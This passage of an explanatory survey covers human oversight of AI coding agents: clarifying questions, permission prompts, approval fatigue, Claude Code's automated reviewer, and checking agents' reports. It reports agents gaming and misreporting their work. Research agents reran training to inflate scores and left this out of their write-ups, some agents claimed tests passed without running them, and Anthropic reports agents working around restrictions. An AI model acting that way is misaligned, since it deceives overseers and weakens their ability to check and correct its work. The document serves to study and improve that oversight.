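| Input, software (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, software (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The results for short tasks fit the claim about goals fairly well. Answering a question about the goal 10% of the way through, after the first or second action, raised success from 40% to 78%, but answering at 30% raised it only to 50%. In one task, the user needed a file for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON by default. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

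But the contrast with inputs is weak. On the same short tasks, the benefit of input information disappeared about as quickly, falling from 13 points at 10% to 3 points at 30%, or about one of the 28 cases. On software tasks, both kinds of information stayed useful throughout, and an answer about the goal at 70% still raised success from 46% to 81%.

The researchers also claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their results show this only in places, most clearly for answers about inputs on short tasks. There, agents succeeded 25% of the time with a very late answer and 33% without one, a difference of about two cases. On software tasks, agents did better with late answers than with none, whether the answers were about goals, inputs or constraints. Late answers can still do damage. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give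 its figures in thousands, and those that tried to convert the existing figures sometimes introduced rounding errors.

The experiment suggests that earlier answers usually help more, and that how much waiting hurts depends heavily on the task. Delay also wastes work. In a set of simulated office tasks, 21.7% of the actions before the 90% mark were unnecessary compared with a fully informed run, while none before the 10% mark were.

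Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each on the office tasks and let them decide when to ask. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

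The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, since every task had something missing and the model asked questions in about half the sessions. It succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two models may differ in much besides their questions. The researchers also say the questions about goals came too late, but on these office tasks, information about the goal made no clear difference at any point in the run.

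These results conflict with HiL-Bench less than they first appear to. Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps in that benchmark unless it could explore first, but reading files or looking through a database seldom depends on the missing detail, so an answer loses little value if it comes afterward. It loses much more if the agent has already written code based on a guess. An agent can ask about an unclear goal immediately, then read what it needs, and ask about the remaining gaps before it starts to build.

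### Choosing which questions to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that questions the user before a separate agent starts fixing a software bug. Its training mainly rewards questions that the user can answer and that seek information affecting whether the agent succeeds. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message, but probably can't explain the order in which the program's internal parts run.

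The researchers removed information from real bug reports and had GPT-5 answer questions from the complete versions. These are the results on 250 reports:

| | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking about two fewer questions per report. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error messages and similar evidence of what went wrong, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. In an earlier analysis, this kind of information was most strongly associated with success, although the margins of error overlapped.

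Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions clutter the agent's input and harm its work. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain such a large loss. Even in the full version of CLARITI, most questions couldn't be answered from the complete report.

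CONTRA, a method from October 2026, needs no training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the idea that a question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. The method works in steps:

1. A model lists possible questions in several rounds, until two rounds in a row add nothing new. It writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behavior, or that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
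3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input. A group's result counts only if at least two of its three programs agree, so a bug in one program can't decide the matter.
5. It asks one question at a time, up to five, and reconsiders the rest after each answer.

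Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list but doesn't specify the order of the result. A function that keeps the original order turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 1, while one that sorts the result returns 1, 3. The question about order is kept because the outputs differ. A question about variable names would be dropped, since the answer wouldn't change how the program behaves.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Averaged over four models, 45.4% of its questions were useful (precision) and it found 38.0% of the gaps in the tasks (recall), for an F1 score of 41.2. The best of three earlier methods scored 27.3. Those methods tended to do poorly on either precision or recall. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, 59% of its questions were useful, but it found only 15% of the gaps. ClarifyGPT, which asks when several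 programs written for the same request behave differently, found 37% of the gaps with GPT-5-mini, but only 14% of its questions were useful. Programs can behave differently because of ordinary bugs, even when the request is clear.

The researchers also compared CONTRA with Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. All three ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B:

| % | Claude Code | OpenHands | CONTRA |
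|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20.86 | 14.34 | 19.05 |
| Recall | 6.26 | 8.42 | 20.73 |
| F1 | 9.63 | 10.61 | 19.86 |
| Complete tasks with a needless question | 5.00 | 32.50 | 5.00 |

CONTRA found about three times as many gaps as Claude Code, and it asked needless questions on no more of the complete tasks. The OpenHands results show why such a test should include complete tasks. OpenHands asked at least one question on nearly a third of them, yet missed more than 90% of the gaps in the incomplete ones. People normally use Claude Code with Anthropic's models, so the comparison with CONTRA is weak evidence of how often Claude Code asks its users questions.

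Better questions made little difference to the finished code. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found more than twice as many gaps as the model did on its own, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models may often have guessed the missing details correctly, or failed to use the answers they received. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, an unresolved gap nearly always means failure.

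Testing every candidate question also takes a lot of computation. A lighter version checks a question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. Its F1 score stayed within 1.8 points of the original for three of the four models, but fell from 50.5 to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that lets the agent work without interruption, then reviews its changes and lists decisions that the request left open. In one demonstration, a user asked for Brotli decoding, a way to read compressed web data, in the Python library Requests. The agent reported success, but the plugin flagged that the feature needed a newer version of another package than Requests required, so some users wouldn't get it. In 40 tasks, the plugin listed 262 such decisions, and 116 of them appeared only in its independent review of the code,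 not in the agent's own account.

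## Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Before a coding agent's turn ends, the user can approve or reject single actions through permission prompts, or interrupt the agent and redirect it. A permission prompt forces a decision even if the user has stopped paying attention, while an interruption depends on the user noticing a problem in time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used approvals and interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026.

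### What people do while the agent works

The Claude Code figures come from complete sessions, so Anthropic could compare new users with experienced ones. A second set of figures comes from 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software run Claude. Anthropic couldn't link those calls into sessions, so it had to classify each one separately. The researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude classified the calls, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked its work against internal data where they could.

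The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to spot a mistake and interrupt. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

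At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

On the API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people supervise individual actions less on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to find.

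### Who stops the agent, and why

An agent can also stop by itself to ask the user something. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for both kinds of stop, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing context or correct Claude | 32% |
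| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic's article gives two versions of a finding about how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. According to the summary, which Kostov copied to an online forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as people interrupt it. According to the body, Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but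 barely exist anywhere else* repeats the version from the body.

Both versions could be true, but the article explains only the second. According to the text around the chart, Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it, and its questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks get harder. The text doesn't give the two rates for the most complex tasks, so readers can't use it to check the summary's "twice as often". The comparison between complex and simple tasks is safer to cite.

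An independent dataset casts doubt on whether Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. These developers aren't typical users, and the two studies may count questions differently. In Anthropic's table, clarifying a vague request accounts for only 13% of Claude's stops, so a narrower definition could produce a much lower count.

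Baumann and colleagues also found that about 46% of the time, the user's next message after a turn corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users therefore objected after a turn roughly ten times as often as they interrupted one. Objecting late does little harm when a turn lasts 20 seconds, the median here, but it could do much more after the longest turns, which ran for nearly an hour.

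### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic interprets the rising rates of auto-approval and interruption as a change in users' strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes the extra interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

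That is plausible, but interruptions could become more common even if users aren't watching more closely. Once a user turns off permission prompts, interrupting is the main way left to control the agent during a turn. A user who would have objected by rejecting a prompt now has to interrupt instead.

This effect could account for the whole increase. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of permission prompts. At that rate, a turn with two prompts would have about a 6% chance of at least one rejection, while interruptions rose by only four percentage points, from 5% to 9% of turns. Unless Anthropic counted rejected prompts as interruptions, experienced users may object less often than new ones.

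Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. They are an unusual group, too, because the figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. The two rates are averages over everyone with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt.

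The number of interruptions is a poor measure of attention. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

The data also don't show whether interruptions caught serious errors. The largest category, missing context or corrections, could include anything from a misnamed variable to an attempt to delete a database. A better test would compare sessions with and without permission prompts and count how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed.

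Surveys and interviews give some evidence that people monitor their agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code among other agents. 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when necessary. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

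But the developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

People who do watch may not understand what they see. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent looking in the wrong folder. Yet participants mostly found the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions illegible. Eleven also switched to other work while they waited, which is hard to avoid when a run might take five seconds or an hour. One participant often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

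### Approval fatigue

Instead of watching Claude Code work, users can approve each action, but they may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 figure is 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when a request gets their attention. But a user can reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, so we shouldn't expect users to approve plans and actions at the same rate.

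Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study that directly tested their attention. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm because only its text had changed.

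Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated reviewer built by Anthropic would have blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, people caught six, so also requiring human approval would have added very little protection.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but something other than session length must explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

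One possible explanation is that the testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Some may also have learned to click through prompts before the study. The result is a reason for concern about how people treat permission prompts, but we can't infer from it how often developers would approve the same commands on a system they cared about.

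### How well people judge the prompts

Some approval prompts give even an attentive user too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them.

Of those cases, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains, a prompt typically shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

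Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't significantly more careful about actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. Code review can't replace a check on actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

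People supervise agents better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

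The group that judged every action let through about 40% of the seven unrequested ones, which is much better than the paid testers' result. This may be because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants didn't get used to a long series of harmless requests, and because everyday actions are easier to judge than shell commands. Automated review let through about 46% of the unrequested actions, so a model isn't always a better reviewer than a person.

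The group with rules did worst, letting through about 60% of the unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until the agent was already working, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yet they saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that judged everything. If the number of prompts were the main problem, fewer prompts should have led to better decisions. But the three designs also differed in several other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

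A yes-or-no prompt may also fail to capture what the user objects to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about their permission decisions. It recommends that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try to reach the same result another way. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

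### Handing approvals to another model

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code takes most approval decisions away from the user. A separate model checks actions that the standing rules don't already allow and blocks those that appear destructive or go beyond what the user authorized. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

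Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The February figures on new users therefore apply to a product that worked quite differently. Someone who starts using Claude Code today may never spend a period approving each action.

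In early tests, auto mode's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

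Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the automated reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior. He also notes that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

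Even a perfect safety reviewer would leave the user with much of the work of checking an agent, because it might block the deletion of a database but wouldn't stop the agent from building the wrong feature. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened far more often over misunderstandings and poor approaches than over risky commands. When asked where they wanted an agent to pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

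## Reports from agents that worked unattended

Someone has to be present to approve or interrupt an agent's actions. In an unattended run, an agent may work for hours before ending its turn with a report. By then, some of its choices may be hard to undo, and the user has to judge the work largely from the agent's own account.

### A research project with a misleading write-up

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents an entire research project. The agents had to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

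The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

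The agents' write-ups gave a much better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If such a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat its true average by about 1.5 points.

The transcripts show both models recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

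Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although the new parts did little. They barely mentioned earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that the models had built on it. Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue, but the write-ups could still mislead readers, mostly because of what they left out.

Newer models had a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked, but didn't mention SDPO or any other source for the method in its write-up.

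The percentages come from a single research problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. Epoch also leaves open whether the agents were cheating, confused or just incoherent. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch had tried six models on its own real work tasks and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### How a reader could have found out

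A reader who had only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect the reruns, but several checks could have exposed the problems:

- Count the training runs in the log and compare the number with the write-up.
- Repeat the final method several times, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and report the average instead of the best result.
- Remove the supposedly new part and train again. If the score stays the same, that part did nothing.
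- Compare the methods after equal training time, as Epoch did.
- Search the transcript for existing methods that the agent considered while designing its own.

A reader who has the records can count the runs and search the transcript with little effort. The other checks require more computing time and somebody who knows how to run the experiment. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes delegating it less valuable.

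Someone who checked in when the reruns began could have stopped them and saved much of the budget. But the interface probably didn't cause the behavior. Owen and Bye think it was reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. More frequent contact with a person would have made this easier to notice, but wouldn't have removed the model's tendency to do it.

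### What the final message covers

Most agent reports are much shorter than a research write-up. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with session logs in a release of the SWE-chat data with 5,851 coding sessions. The software around the model records these logs automatically. On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

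The low coverage is mostly a result of short messages. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so a message with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. Full coverage isn't the goal, since readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. The agents also sent an average of about seven messages per session, and earlier ones may have described earlier work.

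Whether the claims are true matters more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of them by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. In one case, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but running no tests. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The sample deliberately mixed claims that a model had judged in different ways, so 63 in 99 isn't an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

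The model that had judged the claims was also too lenient, accepting 37 of the 63 that the human check rejected. A user who saved time by having this model compare the report with the log would have missed more than half of the unsupported claims in the sample.

Final messages also tended to resemble the agent's original plan when the agent had done something else. If an agent planned to edit a file and run the tests but only read and edited the file, its message might still suggest that it had run the tests. The study groups all actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so it can't show how often this misled anyone. Still, the finding gives users a reason to compare the final message with the log when an agent has departed from its plan.

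A final message that omits many of the agent's actions is only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove its code. In sessions where the developer did so, the message left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions, after adjusting for session length and other factors.

### Pull requests as reports

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. The author describes the changes, and somebody usually reviews them before merging them. When an agent writes both the code and the description, the description is a report on the agent's work that, unlike many reports, comes with the work attached.

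*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Software checked whether the length of each description suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fit the type of task. The software flagged 1.7% of the pull requests as clear mismatches, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

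The method is rough. In a test against human labels, it found 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also suggests that badly wrong descriptions are uncommon, since it found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their code.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it contained placeholder or generic text.

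Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of that difference comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%. The association between flagging and lower acceptance remained significant after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it is weaker than the first two percentages suggest.

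*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) suggests that reviewers quickly check for empty changes, descriptions that seem too short for the amount of code, and template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). It also recommends flagging very short descriptions. It advises companies that build agents to train the agents to describe the change as a whole instead of joining the notes they wrote at each step.

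Code can be wrong even when its description is accurate, so somebody still has to review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines how review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

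The company reached the goal after ten months. Its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests (%) | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 21 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
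| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19 | about 84 |

If the percentages apply to all the pull requests in each period, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The unreviewed pull requests grew so much because their share rose from 11% to 32% and the total was much larger.

Human review became less common mainly because there was much more to review. Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

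The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written pull requests weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence is reassuring but incomplete, since these measures don't capture bugs that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

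Public projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so the gap may reflect who submits the most AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

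### How long it takes to check a run

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions overnight. Reading all of them at 30 seconds each would take 200 minutes, or more than three hours. A user might read a random sample of 20 in ten minutes. If eight of the 400 actions were bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 373/393) ≈ 34%

Each fraction is the chance that the sample misses one more bad action. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action, the user would need to read about 124 actions, which takes just over an hour. If only one action was bad, such as the deletion of a folder, a sample of 20 would have a 5% chance of including it. The calculation assumes that the user recognizes a bad action on sight.

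Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare mistakes. It works better for habits, such as repeatedly using an unreliable source, because a habit affects many actions.

A targeted search can take far less work. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3% of actions matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, a run of 400 actions would contain about one match, which a person could inspect in less than a minute. But the list can include only known dangers, and it wouldn't have caught the repeated training runs in Epoch's experiment, because each was an ordinary action.

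Better software for reading logs also saves time. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a viewer for long agent runs, eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They averaged 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 in an existing viewer. At those rates, answering 14 questions about a run would take 21 minutes instead of 34, which is still a lot of work for someone who delegated the task to save time.

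### Which report designs help people find errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could watch and steer the agent, but they also had other tasks running. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent had recorded its steps, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

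The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer and linked to screenshots as evidence. A checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants could also open the full log.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. Each design had its own tasks, with only two wrong answers per design, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

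Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since a sequence of steps can seem sensible even when one step is bad. Participants liked the full log least, but on average they ranked it best for checking an answer.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log, which is no meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new design, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log.

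The check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account in the log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. A real product that takes its checklist from the agent would have the same weakness. Participants could do the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the designs.

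Each kind of report makes some errors easier to find and leaves others hidden:

| Report design | What it helps the user find | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Results that are obviously wrong or not what the user wanted | Failed attempts, shortcuts and skipped checks |
| Full log | Almost anything the agent did | Little in principle, but important details are hard to find |
| Evidence for each claim | Claims with nothing to support them | Anything the agent doesn't mention |
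| List of assumptions | Guesses the user disagrees with | Guesses the agent didn't recognize or report |
| Questions left open | Missing information and decisions for the user | Problems the agent wrongly considers settled |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about results to the action that verified it, and marking claims that no action verified. This would have exposed the agent that reported passing tests without running them. It would have helped less in the Epoch case, where the write-ups misled readers by leaving things out.

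A list of assumptions would have helped with the aquarium price, but an agent can also leave things off such a list, as Fang and colleagues found with their plugin for reviewing finished code. It therefore makes sense for the surrounding software to generate part of the report from the log, including the number of experiments, the tests that ran and any commands that are hard to undo. The agent can explain those facts but can't leave them out.

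### When developers want agents to pause

A report can't undo a harmful action, so developers also specify when an agent should stop and ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies mostly on the models' judgment instead of fixed rules. Anthropic treats the document as the "final authority" on Claude's behavior, so other training and instructions should be consistent with it.

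The January 2026 text says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, for example by asking a question while it continues with other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

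OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, puts more weight on agreeing on limits beforehand. In the 2025 version, an agent should work within an agreed scope that covers which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. Each scope must also end at a set time or condition, and the agent must then stop unless someone extends it. Making difficult decisions at the start reduces the need for pauses later, although HiL-Bench shows that some gaps become visible only once the work has begun.

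Neither approach guarantees that an agent will stop. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Rules about pausing also wouldn't have solved the problem in Epoch's experiment. The reruns destroyed nothing and stayed within the computing budget, so an agent could follow such rules and still produce a misleading result. The relevant rule is to report honestly, and Anthropic's constitution expects Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do. Honesty matters more when an agent can make reversible choices without pausing, because a user can easily reverse a choice only if they learn about it before much other work depends on it.

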